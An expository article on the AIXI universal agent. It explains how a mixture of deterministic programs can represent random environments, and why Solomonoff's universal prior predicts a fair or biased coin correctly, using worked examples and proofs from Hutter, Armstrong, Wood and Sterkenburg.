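# Randomness and ignorance in the AIXI model of a universal agent

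## The AIXI agent and the two kinds of uncertainty

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to define what it would mean to act as well as possible in a world the agent initially knows nothing about, except that a computer could in principle simulate it. The agent acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and chooses each action to maximize the total reward it expects over its lifetime. It bases its expectations on a weighted sum over every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, with shorter programs given more weight. AIXI combines this sum, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of induction, with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of planning under uncertainty.

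A program run twice on the same input gives the same output, so an agent whose hypotheses are all programs would seem to assume a deterministic world. In 2020 the AI researcher David Krueger asked on the web forum LessWrong, *is there any work on incorporating aleatoric uncertainty*. If he understood the model correctly, he wrote, AIXI assumes that its environment is deterministic, and so its only uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance rather than randomness. He also asked what would happen if the agent did not make that assumption, or if the assumption were false. The question combines several separate issues. An agent whose hypotheses are all deterministic programs could still predict a random world correctly, and it could do so without being able to tell that the world is random.

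### A coin of known bias and a coin of unknown bias

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice) is due to chance in the process itself, so learning more about the process would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to the predictor's ignorance, and more evidence can reduce it. In their example, someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail as they are about how a coin will land, but a dictionary would tell them what the word means.

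Two coins illustrate the difference. Coin A is fair, and the agent knows it. Coin B comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads four times in five and the other half land heads one time in five, and the agent does not know which kind it has. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for either coin, since for coin B it is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2. Suppose both coins land heads. For coin A, the probability of another head is still 1/2. For coin B, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of another head becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a second head, it is about 0.76, and over many tosses it settles near 0.8 or 0.2. The tosses remove the agent's epistemic uncertainty about which kind of coin it has, while the remaining one-in-five chance that a toss lands on the less likely side is aleatoric uncertainty.

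Whether uncertainty about a coin toss counts as randomness or ignorance depends on how the coin is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict its fall better than chance, and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of analysis. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise make an exception for Laplace's demon, the imaginary being that knows the state of every particle. They also find the word "reducible" rather blurry on closer inspection, since an extra measurement can separate cases that had looked random. This dependence matters more for AIXI than for most learners because its hypotheses cover every computable description of the coin, including those that track the physics of the toss.

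Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute to Bayesians the argument that the distinction can be ignored because an agent that has to decide now may have no use for knowing where its uncertainty comes from. A single bet on heads is worth as much with coin A as with coin B. The argument weakens once the agent can wait or investigate, because watching a toss of coin B, unlike one of coin A, improves the next bet. AIXI has to act in every cycle, but some of its actions can be experiments.

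### Histories, policies and environments

In the formal model the agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment answers with a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The actions and percepts up to that point form the history,

$$h_{<k} = a_1e_1\,a_2e_2\dots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns the history into the next action, or into probabilities for it. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that turns the history and the latest action into probabilities for the next percept. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write these as $\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$, and the product over all cycles gives the probability of a whole sequence of percepts:

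$$\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \prod_{k=1}^{m}\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

In a deterministic environment, every factor in the product is 0 or 1, so the actions determine the percepts, whereas in a stochastic environment they determine only the percepts' probabilities. If the observations are tosses of coin A, the probability of heads is 1/2 in each cycle, whatever the agent has done. If a machine plays back a recording of yesterday's tosses, the environment is deterministic, but an agent that has never seen the recording can't predict the observations any better than it could predict live tosses.

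*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and environment as two machines joined by two tapes. Each machine writes on the tape that the other reads, and each has a private work tape. The agent therefore learns about the environment only through percepts. It also cannot take for granted that the present resembles an earlier moment, because the complete history replaces the "state" of ordinary reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), and a complete history never recurs. Two tosses of the same coin are therefore formally different situations, and any similarity between them has to come from the agent's hypotheses.

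### Programs, complexity and missing probability

Those hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. When $U$ runs a program $q$ with the actions $a_{1:m}$ as input, it prints the percepts $e_{1:m}$, written $U(q, a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}$. It must print each percept before it reads the next action. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

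$$K(x) := \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A very short program can output a string of a million ones, but a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Choosing a different universal machine changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. No program computes $K$ for every string, so one can only approach the value from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs.

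An environment also has a complexity, which can differ greatly from the complexity of what it produces. For a stochastic environment $\mu$, $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Hutter points out that in a noisy world, whether the noise comes from quantum mechanics, chaos or an erratic human, the complexity of the percepts grows in proportion to their number, while the rules behind them may stay very simple. The rule for coin A, "heads with probability one half, every time", takes only a few bits to state, but describing a million tosses takes about a million bits.

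Solomonoff turned this preference for short programs into a probability. Suppose that fair coin flips supply the bits of a program, and $U$ runs whatever comes up. A particular program of $\ell$ bits then turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The star stands for any continuation, and the sum includes only minimal programs, which have no bits beyond those $U$ needs to print $x$. The coin flips in this definition are a way of weighting programs, not a claim about the world. Once the bits are on the tape, the machine runs deterministically.

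Some programs print $x$ and then compute for ever without printing another symbol. Their weight counts towards $M(x)$ but towards neither $M(x0)$ nor $M(x1)$. If programs with a total weight of 0.10 print $x$, for instance, those that go on with a 0 might weigh 0.06 and those that go on with a 1 might weigh 0.03, and the remaining 0.01 falls silent. So

$$M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1),$$

where a true probability would give equality. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may have gaps of this sort, and the missing amount is the semimeasure loss. $M$ is also lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it by estimates that only rise: it runs all programs side by side for longer and longer, and adds the weight of each one that has printed $x$ so far.

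### The formula, term by term

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent into one line. In cycle $k$, with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\dots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum includes every program $q$ that, when run on the full sequence of actions, prints exactly the full sequence of percepts, both past percepts and the future ones the agent is considering. Each such program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so one extra bit of length halves its weight. A program that conflicts with the actual past fails this condition for every possible future, so it is permanently excluded. AIXI learns by eliminating programs in this way, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

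The bracket to the left of that sum holds the reward the agent would collect in the imagined future. The formula multiplies reward by weight and then works backwards in time, summing over the possible percepts of each cycle and then maximizing over the actions that precede them. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will have seen $e_k$ before it chooses $a_{k+1}$. If all the maxima were on the far left, the agent would have to commit in advance to a fixed list of actions. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent's best reply where AIXI averages over percepts. AIXI carries out only the first action of its plan, receives the real percept, and recalculates.

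Suppose that in the last cycle only three programs are still consistent with the agent's history. Their lengths are 3, 4 and 5, so their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. If the agent goes left, the shortest program prints a reward of 1 and the others print 0. If it goes right, the shortest prints 0 and the others print 1. Going left scores 4/32 and going right scores 3/32, so AIXI goes left. When the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the shortest program has probability 4/7 and the other two together have 3/7. All three programs are deterministic, so these probabilities come entirely from the agent not knowing which one is running.

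The determinism that Krueger noticed is in the condition under the last sum, $U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}$. Given the actions, a program either prints these percepts or it does not, and the condition does not allow $q$ to print heads with probability one half. Hutter himself refers to a "deterministic program q" when explaining the formula. Judging by the notation, every probability in AIXI therefore appears to measure ignorance of the kind in the three-program case.

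Hutter never restricted his claims for the agent to deterministic worlds. His 2003 exposition requires only that some computable probability distribution generates the environment. A footnote leaves open whether truly stochastic processes exist, and adds that quantum indeterminacy comes very close. The 2012 article states in a single sentence that noisy environments are mixtures of deterministic ones, so the formula includes them automatically. The replies to Krueger's question were similar. Charlie Steiner, another forum member, answered that AIXI, faced with a sequence of coin flips, would stop modelling the sequence and put the next bit at 50/50. When Krueger asked for a reference, Steiner could only name a textbook from memory and guess at the chapter.

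### AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

The planning part of the formula works with any assignment of probabilities to percepts, and different choices for the last sum give different agents.

AIμ is the agent that already knows its environment. It replaces the sum over programs with $\mu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$, where $\mu$ is the true environment. By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward in $\mu$. When AIμ bets on coin A, it has nothing left to learn about the coin, and its remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Even this classification is a matter of interpretation, because Hutter introduces $\mu$ as a distribution over deterministic environments. He says this can mean either that the environment behaves stochastically or that it is deterministic and the agent has only partial information about which one it is. He adds that the two interpretations can be combined.

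AIξ does not know the environment but has a list $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates, each with a prior weight $w(\nu)$. It plans with the Bayesian mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) := \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

As the history grows, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the percepts so far, and rescales:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<k}) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})}{\xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})}.$$

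The agent's predictive distribution for the next percept is the average of the candidates' predictions under these weights. Coin B is the simplest interesting case, with two candidates at weight 1/2 each, and the step from 0.5 to 0.68 was one update of such a mixture. Learning is gradual here because a head makes the tails-favouring candidate less credible without ruling it out, whereas it would rule out a deterministic program that had predicted tails. This form also seems to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, with ignorance represented in $w$ and chance within each $\nu$.

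AIXI uses the universal mixture, in which $\mathcal{M}$ contains all lower semicomputable environments (those whose probabilities a machine can approximate from below), including semimeasures, with weights such as $2^{-K(\nu)}$. This class includes Coin A, as a stochastic environment with a very short description, and every program that plays back one fixed recording. AIXI can therefore be written as a sum over deterministic programs or as a sum over environments that may be stochastic, and with suitable weights the two forms coincide. Hutter treats AIξ and AIXI as the same agent, while Kim and Lee use "AIXI" for the optimal policy in a mixture over any countable class. The difference between a chosen class and the universal one becomes important when the chosen class omits the true environment.

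No computer can run AIXI. Evaluating its formula exactly requires determining which programs will eventually print the next percept and which will run forever without printing it, and no algorithm can do that in general. Hutter called the agent limit-computable in 2012, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but AIXI in its default form is not limit-computable.

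AIXI is still useful as a reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, take AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, which real systems can only approach from below. They specify that AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but need not do best in any particular one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) starts from the same ideal agent, with the same weight $2^{-\ell}$ on programs, but objects that it leaves out the resources the agent's own computation uses. Nobody can run AIXI to test how it responds to a coin, so an answer to Krueger has to come from proofs about the formula or from experiments with computable agents that approximate it.

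## How a known random environment becomes a mixture of deterministic ones

AIμ, the agent that already knows its environment, is the simplest case for checking whether deterministic hypotheses can represent chance. Because the rules of the environment are known, the only issue is how to write them down formally. Hutter does this in two ways, as weights on deterministic functions and as probabilities of percepts, and a theorem connects the two.

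### From one function to a distribution over functions

Hutter's 2003 exposition begins with a known, deterministic environment, a function $q$ that turns the actions so far into the percepts so far, $e_{1:k}=q(a_{1:k})$. The function is chronological, meaning that no percept depends on a later action. Together, a deterministic policy and this function fix the whole history. If the numbers of actions, percepts and cycles are finite, the agent can work through every possible behaviour before the first cycle, add up the rewards for each and pick the best. It then learns nothing new from the percepts it receives. Hutter remarks that this unrealistic assumption has trivialized everything.

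He then replaces $q$ with a probability distribution $\mu(q)$ over such functions. If $V_q^\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects in environment $q$, AIμ follows the policy with the highest average

$$V_\mu^\pi=\sum_q\mu(q)\,V_q^\pi.$$

The agent now learns from percepts by eliminating the functions that conflict with them, just as AIXI eliminates programs. Hutter calls this the functional form because the agent chooses among whole policies and averages over whole environments.

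The two coins from the previous section fit this form. If the agent's actions have no effect on the tosses and its life lasts three cycles, only eight functions matter, one for each sequence of three heads or tails. Each function fixes all three outcomes in advance. For coin A, which the agent knows to be fair, every function has weight 1/8. A first head rules out four of them. Of the remaining four, two give heads on the second toss and two give tails, so the probability of another head is still 1/2.

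The same eight recordings can represent coin B, from the bag of biased coins, if three heads and three tails each get a weight of 0.26 and the other six sequences each get 0.08. After a first head, the remaining recordings have a total weight of 0.5. Those with a second head have a total weight of 0.34, so the probability of another head is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. Bayes' rule gave the same figure when the hypotheses were two biased coins.

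### Two readings of the same weights

Hutter's two readings of $\mu$, as chance in the environment or as partial information about which $q$ is the true one, can apply together. Coin B is an example, because the agent does not know which coin came out of the bag and chance decides how that coin lands. The weights 0.26 and 0.08 do not distinguish the contribution of the bag from that of the tosses.

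In his first account of the agent, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter introduces a probabilistic environment as a distribution over deterministic ones and says of the two readings, "The interpretation does not matter in the following." Under either reading, the agent knows only $\mu$. His 2003 exposition drops this sentence. There he assumes that $\mu$ "describes the true stochastic behavior of the environment" and leaves the agent's beliefs about an unknown $\mu$ to AIξ. He also adds the word "subjective" to the reading on which the agent merely lacks information.

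The later version therefore assigns chance to $\mu$ and belief to $\xi$, which is close to the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But the formulas for AIμ are the same in both papers apart from notation, and they don't depend on this assignment. Hutter also did not claim that the world contains any chance for $\mu$ to describe. In a footnote that appears in both papers, he called the existence of stochastic processes a difficult question, adding the word "truly" before "stochastic" in the later version.

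One answer to Krueger's question mostly quoted the 2003 passage on the two readings. The passage shows that Hutter intended AIμ for stochastic worlds, but not why a sum over deterministic functions is good enough for them. Explaining that takes two further steps.

### From weights to percept probabilities and back

*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) follows the usual practice of defining a stochastic environment directly by its percept probabilities, with no mention of functions $q$. Hutter gets from his weights to such probabilities with one identity:

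$$\mu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k})=e_{1:k}}\mu(q).$$

The probability of receiving particular percepts in response to particular actions is the total weight of the functions that would return those percepts for those actions. For coin B, two of the eight recordings begin with two heads, so the probability that the first two flips are heads is 0.26 + 0.08 = 0.34.

The opposite direction matters more for Krueger's question. For any stochastic environment $\nu$ and any finite lifetime, there are weights $\mu(q)$ that reproduce $\nu$. One can construct them by making all the random draws in advance and recording them in a table with one entry for every sequence of actions the agent might take. The procedure first draws a percept from $\nu$ for each possible first action. Then, for each possible second action, it draws a percept from $\nu$ given the history so far, and it continues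 this way to the last cycle. The finished table is a deterministic function $q$, and its weight $\mu(q)$ is the product of the probabilities of all the draws.

We can check the result by fixing one sequence of actions and adding up the weights of all tables that return a given sequence of percepts for it. The entries for other action sequences take every possible value in this sum, so their probabilities add up to one. The sum therefore equals the product of the factors $\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$ along the chosen sequence, which is the probability that $\nu$ gives to those percepts.

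The tables grow quickly. With two actions and two percepts, a table for a life of one cycle has two entries, so there are four possible tables. Two cycles need six entries, which gives 64 tables, and three cycles need fourteen entries, which gives 16,384. Each table is still finite, so some program can print its entries on demand.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the same idea geometrically. Roughly speaking, stochastic environments lie in the convex hull of the deterministic ones. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, so the convex hull of the numbers 1 and 2 is the interval from 1 to 2. The treatise's example is a choice between two doors, one with a cat behind it and the other with a dog. Each arrangement of the animals is deterministic, but a person who averages over both arrangements makes a probabilistic prediction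 about either door.

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proved a version of the result for partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In these models a hidden state changes at random and the agent sees only signals of it. Armstrong moved all the randomness into the initial state, which includes a randomly drawn plan for resolving every later chance event. The environment then runs deterministically. An agent that knows such an environment can learn only about its initial state. However, the number of states grows with the number of turns. The general construction turns a five-state example into one with 488,281,250 states, although eight would have been enough.

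A commenter under Krueger's question similarly suggested treating a stochastic environment as a deterministic program with a pseudorandom number generator whose seed the agent doesn't know. Charlie Steiner agreed, and compared it to a future encrypted with an unknown one-time pad (a random key as long as the message). The pad is the more exact comparison because of the length of its key. A ten-bit seed selects among at most 1,024 continuations, so it can reproduce the probabilities of a fair coin for at most ten tosses. Matching the coin for a whole lifetime requires one bit of hidden key per toss.

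### Why both forms choose the same actions

Once $\mu$ gives percept probabilities, the agent can choose one action at a time, using the alternating sums and maxima of the AIXI formula, instead of comparing whole policies. Hutter calls this the iterative form. His Theorem 5 states that it produces the same actions as the functional form if the identity above links their environments.

In the 2000 paper, Hutter writes out the proof for an agent with two cycles left and says that the general case differs only in messier notation. He first fixes a policy and groups the functions $q$ by the percepts they would return to it. All functions in a group give the policy the same reward, so the reward factors out of the sum over that group. By the identity, the remaining weights add up to the probability of those percepts. The value of a policy therefore depends on $\mu(q)$ only through percept probabilities.

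It remains to show that choosing a whole policy in advance is no better or worse than choosing each action when its turn comes. A policy for the last cycle is a rule $f$ that assigns an action to each percept the agent might see first. Since $f$ can treat each percept separately, the best rule consists of the best action for each percept:

$$\max_{f}\sum_{e}g(e,f(e))=\sum_{e}\max_{a}g(e,a),$$

where $g(e,a)$ is the probability of $e$ times the expected reward for answering it with $a$. Suppose that percepts 0 and 1 are equally likely. After percept 0, action 0 is worth 0.2 and action 1 is worth 0.6. After percept 1, action 0 is worth 0.9 and action 1 is worth 0.3. The four possible rules have expected rewards of 0.25, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.75. The best of them takes action 1 after percept 0 and action 0 after percept 1. An agent that waits for the percept and then takes the better action does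 exactly the same, and expects ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.75. Repeating the exchange for every earlier cycle turns one large choice among policies into the alternating sequence of the iterative form.

### Four response functions and one set of probabilities

Different weights $\mu(q)$ can produce the same percept probabilities. The smallest example has one cycle, two actions and two percepts, and so four response functions. The last three columns of the table show three ways to distribute weight over these functions.

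| Response function | Percept after action 0 | Percept after action 1 | Constant mixture | Copy–invert mixture | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Copy the action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Invert the action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In all three mixtures, percept 1 has probability ½ after either action, even though the action never affects the percept in the constant mixture and always does in the copy–invert mixture. The same holds if "copy" and "invert" each have weight $t$ and the two constant functions each have weight ½ − $t$, for any $t$ from 0 to ½. Since the four weights add up to one, three of them are free, but there are only two percept probabilities. With two cycles, there are 63 free weights and ten probabilities. The percept probabilities therefore do not determine the weights.

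The mixtures differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose it takes action 0 and receives percept 1. Under the constant mixture, action 1 would also have produced percept 1. Under the copy–invert mixture, it would have produced percept 0, and under the even mixture, either percept would have been equally likely. The agent has only one history, so it can't check what the other action would have produced.

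Armstrong makes the difference precise by imagining several agents that share one environment. He calls two environments equivalent if no single agent could tell them apart, and counterfactually equivalent if a group of agents sharing the environment couldn't either. Suppose one agent takes action 0 and another takes action 1, both facing the same response function. The first receives percept 0 and the second receives percept 1 only under "copy", so the probability of this outcome is 0 in the constant mixture, 1/4 in the even mixture and 1/2 in the copy–invert mixture. To define such probabilities for a stochastic environment, Armstrong adopts the convention that agents in the same state on the same turn move to the same next state if they take the same action, and that all other draws are independent. The percept probabilities alone don't determine which mixture represents the coin in the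 example, but this convention selects the even mixture.

AIμ makes the same choice under all of these mixtures, because its value formula uses only the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes. For example, let percept 1 carry a reward of 1, with probability 0.5 after action 0 and 0.8 after action 1. Two sets of weights that match these probabilities are 0.5 for "copy", 0.2 for "invert" and 0.3 for "always 1", or 0.3 for "copy", 0.5 for "always 1" and 0.2 for "always 0". The first set gives a 0.2 chance that action 1 fails where action 0 would have succeeded, and the second gives no chance of this. AIμ takes action 1 in both cases and expects a reward of 0.8.

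The difference would become observable if the same response function stayed in force for a second cycle. An agent that tried action 0 and then action 1 would see two equal percepts under the constant mixture and two different ones under the copy–invert mixture. The two mixtures would then be different environments by Hutter's identity, since they give different probabilities to the sequence of two percepts, and AIμ would take the difference into account. The weights are arbitrary only where they concern responses that no single history could reveal.

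When the environment is known, every $q$ in the functional form is deterministic, but every stochastic environment has a matching $\mu(q)$ over a finite lifetime. This confirms Hutter's 2012 remark that noisy environments are mixtures of deterministic ones. Krueger's statement that AIXI assumes determinism therefore describes the notation correctly but is wrong about which environments the agent can handle. The functional form does assume that there is a definite fact about what each untaken action would have produced, which someone who believes in real chance might reject. The iterative form drops that assumption without changing any of the agent's actions, and Kim and Lee define AIXI in terms of percept probabilities from the start.

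Krueger also infers that an agent with deterministic hypotheses has only epistemic uncertainty, but this fails for coin A. Each toss eliminates half of the remaining recordings, so the agent keeps learning which recording is playing. Yet no earlier toss can reduce its uncertainty about the next one, even though that uncertainty is formally ignorance of $q$.

Hutter notes that Theorem 5 holds for every chronological semimeasure, including the universal one, so the functional and iterative forms of AIXI also agree. Someone who knows $\mu$ can choose mixture weights that reproduce the coin exactly, but AIXI's weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ depend only on program length, not on the true environment.

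## Why deterministic programs predict a fair coin correctly

Even with these fixed weights, AIXI's forecast for the next toss of coin A approaches 1/2. The reason is easiest to see in the case without actions, where the universal prior $M$ predicts a sequence of bits, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

Solomonoff's method forecasts coin tosses from the sum over all programs, not from the shortest program alone. The shortest program for a record of a million fair tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record, and resembles a memorized list more than a theory of the coin. The person who opened the forum thread *Solomonoff induction on a random string* expected the method to form an "epicly bad hypothesis" in this situation. A participant objected that a terabyte of noise would lead to a program of about a terabyte, which is true of the shortest program but not of every program in the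 sum.

### A program that keeps reading its tape

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define $M$ with a monotone Turing machine. This machine reads its input tape and writes its output tape in one direction only, and it has a separate work tape for calculations. It can't erase or change a symbol it has printed, so reading more input can only lengthen the output. It can also print part of its output before it has read its whole program. A program for $x$ is the part of the input tape that the machine has read by the time it has printed $x$, and any amount of unread tape may follow.

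Consider a header of $c$ bits that makes the machine copy every later input bit to the output. To print a record $x$ of $n$ tosses, the machine reads the header and then the $n$ bits of $x$, so this program has length $c+n$ and weight $2^{-c-n}$. Printing one more head takes one more input bit, and so does printing one more tail. Each continuation therefore has weight $2^{-c-n-1}$, and among programs with this header the probability of heads is

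$$\frac{2^{-c-n-1}}{2^{-c-n}}=\frac12.$$

With a ten-bit header and three tosses, for example, the record has weight 1/8,192 and each continuation has weight 1/16,384.

Each toss eliminates half of the remaining tapes, as it did with the eight recordings of coin A. The recordings ran out after three cycles, but each tape is infinitely long. The probability of 1/2 comes entirely from the bits the machine has not yet read.

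Other programs also print $x$ but make different predictions. One copies exactly $n$ bits and then prints zeros forever. Describing $n$ takes $K(n)$ bits, so this program's weight is about $2^{-K(n)}$ times that of the plain copying program. Most numbers near a million take about twenty bits or more to describe, so for such $n$ the program adds roughly a millionth or less to the predicted probability of tails. Programs that exploit a pattern in $x$ could matter more, but a fair coin seldom produces a pattern that shortens the record much, because the chance that a program can shorten it by $k$ bits is at most about $2^{-k}$.

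A program that copies its tape never halts, but some participants in the forum thread assumed that every program prints a finite string and halts. One of them designed an encoding in which certain symbols add a zero to the output just before the program halts, and argued that the forecast would then lean towards zero no matter how long the data became. These symbols have no effect on the copying program, because it never reaches that point.

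### Biased coins and every other computable chance process

Copying the tape produces only fair tosses. For a coin that lands heads four times in five, like half the coins in coin B's bag, the header can contain a small decoder instead:

| Next bits on the tape | What the machine does | Share of tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | Prints heads | 3/4 |
| 111 or 1101 | Prints tails | 3/16 |
| 1100 | Prints nothing and starts again with the bits that follow | 1/16 |

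Heads has four times the share of tails, and restarting does not change that ratio, so the probability of heads is exactly 0.8. The rule comes from reading the tape as a binary fraction and printing heads if it is below 0.8, which is 0.110011001100… in binary. After reading 1100, the machine has matched one full period of the pattern, so it starts the comparison again.

Several tapes lead to the same toss, and their weights add up to the right probability, even though no single program here has weight 0.8. This decoder uses two tape bits per toss on average, while arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, would need only about 0.72. The extra bits don't affect the forecast, because the larger number of longer programs exactly offsets their lower individual weights.

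A forum participant tried to break this balance. In the proposed encoding, programs that copy the tape are cheap, while every other program must follow each useful bit with nine zeros or print nothing. For a source that gives 1 five times in six, copying then has more weight than the correct decoder, and the forecast stays near 1/2. The calculation is right about that machine, but the machine is not universal as Wood and colleagues define the word. They require a header $I(i)$ for every monotone machine $T_i$ such that

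$$U(I(i)\,p)=T_i(p)\quad\text{for every } p.$$

After the header, $U$ must process the rest of the tape exactly as $T_i$ would. An awkward encoding can therefore make the header longer, but it can't increase the number of bits needed for each toss.

*A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) gives a full proof of Leonid Levin's theorem that every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$, not only those for coins, has a decoder, a monotone machine that turns a random tape into output beginning with $x$ with probability $\nu(x)$. The proof assigns tapes to outputs in stages. A program computes rising estimates of $\nu(x)$, and whenever an estimate exceeds the share of tapes that already lead to $x$, the construction assigns more tapes to $x$. It takes them from the tapes that lead to $x$ without its last bit but have no further output yet. There are always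 enough of these because $\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x)$, and in the limit the share of tapes that lead to $x$ equals $\nu(x)$.

$M$'s success at predicting a fair coin doesn't depend on its definition putting fair coin flips on the tape. Sterkenburg shows that any computable source can fill the tape, as long as it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. For example, tapes filled by the 0.8 coin produce exactly the same class of priors if one also changes the universal machine to suit them.

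### From a sum over programs to a mixture

Wood and colleagues use these ingredients to prove that $M$ is a universal mixture. Their Lemma 10 takes a list $T_1,T_2,\dots$ of all monotone machines, with headers $I(1),I(2),\dots$ of which none is the beginning of another. The definition of $M$ carries over to any machine $T$ in place of $U$:

$$\lambda_T(x):=\sum_{p\,:\,T(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Every program $q$ that makes $U$ print something consists of one header $I(i)$ and a remainder $p$, and it can be split in only one way. The sum over $q$ therefore becomes a sum over headers and, for each header, a sum over remainders:

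$$M(x)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*}2^{-\ell(q)}=\sum_i\;\sum_{p\,:\,U(I(i)p)=x*}2^{-\ell(I(i)p)}.$$

The length of the whole program is the length of the header plus the length of the remainder, and $U$ prints on $I(i)p$ what $T_i$ prints on $p$. The factor for the header can then move in front of the inner sum:

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x).$$

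This has the form of a mixture. Its weights add up to at most one, by Kraft's inequality for such codes. Its components are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Every such semimeasure is included by Levin's theorem, and every component $\lambda_T$ is lower semicomputable because a program can approximate it from below, just as it can approximate $M$. That completes the proof. The identity excludes the empty string, because $M$ gives it probability one and a universal mixture gives it less.

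The proof only sorts the tapes by their headers. For the fair coin, $T_i$ is the copying machine and $\lambda_{T_i}(x)=2^{-n}$. The program's $n$ literal bits contribute the factor $2^{-n}$, which is the probability of $n$ tosses under a stochastic hypothesis, and only the $c$ bits of the header lower the prior weight of the hypothesis itself. The million-bit program and the short rule "heads with probability one half" therefore describe the same contribution to $M$.

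If machine $T_j$ generates $\nu$, the identity implies that $M(x)\ge 2^{-\ell(I(j))}\nu(x)$ for every non-empty $x$, since the other terms in the sum can't be negative. $M$ is then said to dominate $\nu$, meaning that its probability for a string can be smaller than $\nu$'s by at most a fixed factor, however long the string is. The convergence proof depends on this bound.

### Exact identity and agreement up to a constant

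Lemma 13 gives the converse. For any universal mixture with lower semicomputable weights, Wood and colleagues construct a universal machine whose prior is that mixture. They write each weight as a sum of powers of one half and give the corresponding machine one header for each term. A weight of 0.625, for instance, is 1/2 + 1/8, so the machine gets a header of one bit and another of three bits. Together, the two lemmas prove their Theorem 14, that the class of Solomonoff priors and the class of universal mixtures are identical.

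Earlier work had shown only that any Solomonoff prior $M$ and any universal mixture $\xi$ agree up to constants:

$$M(x)\le c_1\,\xi(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\xi(x)\le c_2\,M(x)\quad\text{for all }x.$$

This allows quite different forecasts. Suppose $M$ assigns probability 0.10 to $x$ followed by heads and 0.10 to $x$ followed by tails, while $\xi$ assigns them 0.20 and 0.05. The two probabilities for each sequence differ only by a factor of two, but after $x$ the probability of heads is 0.5 under $M$ and 0.8 under $\xi$.

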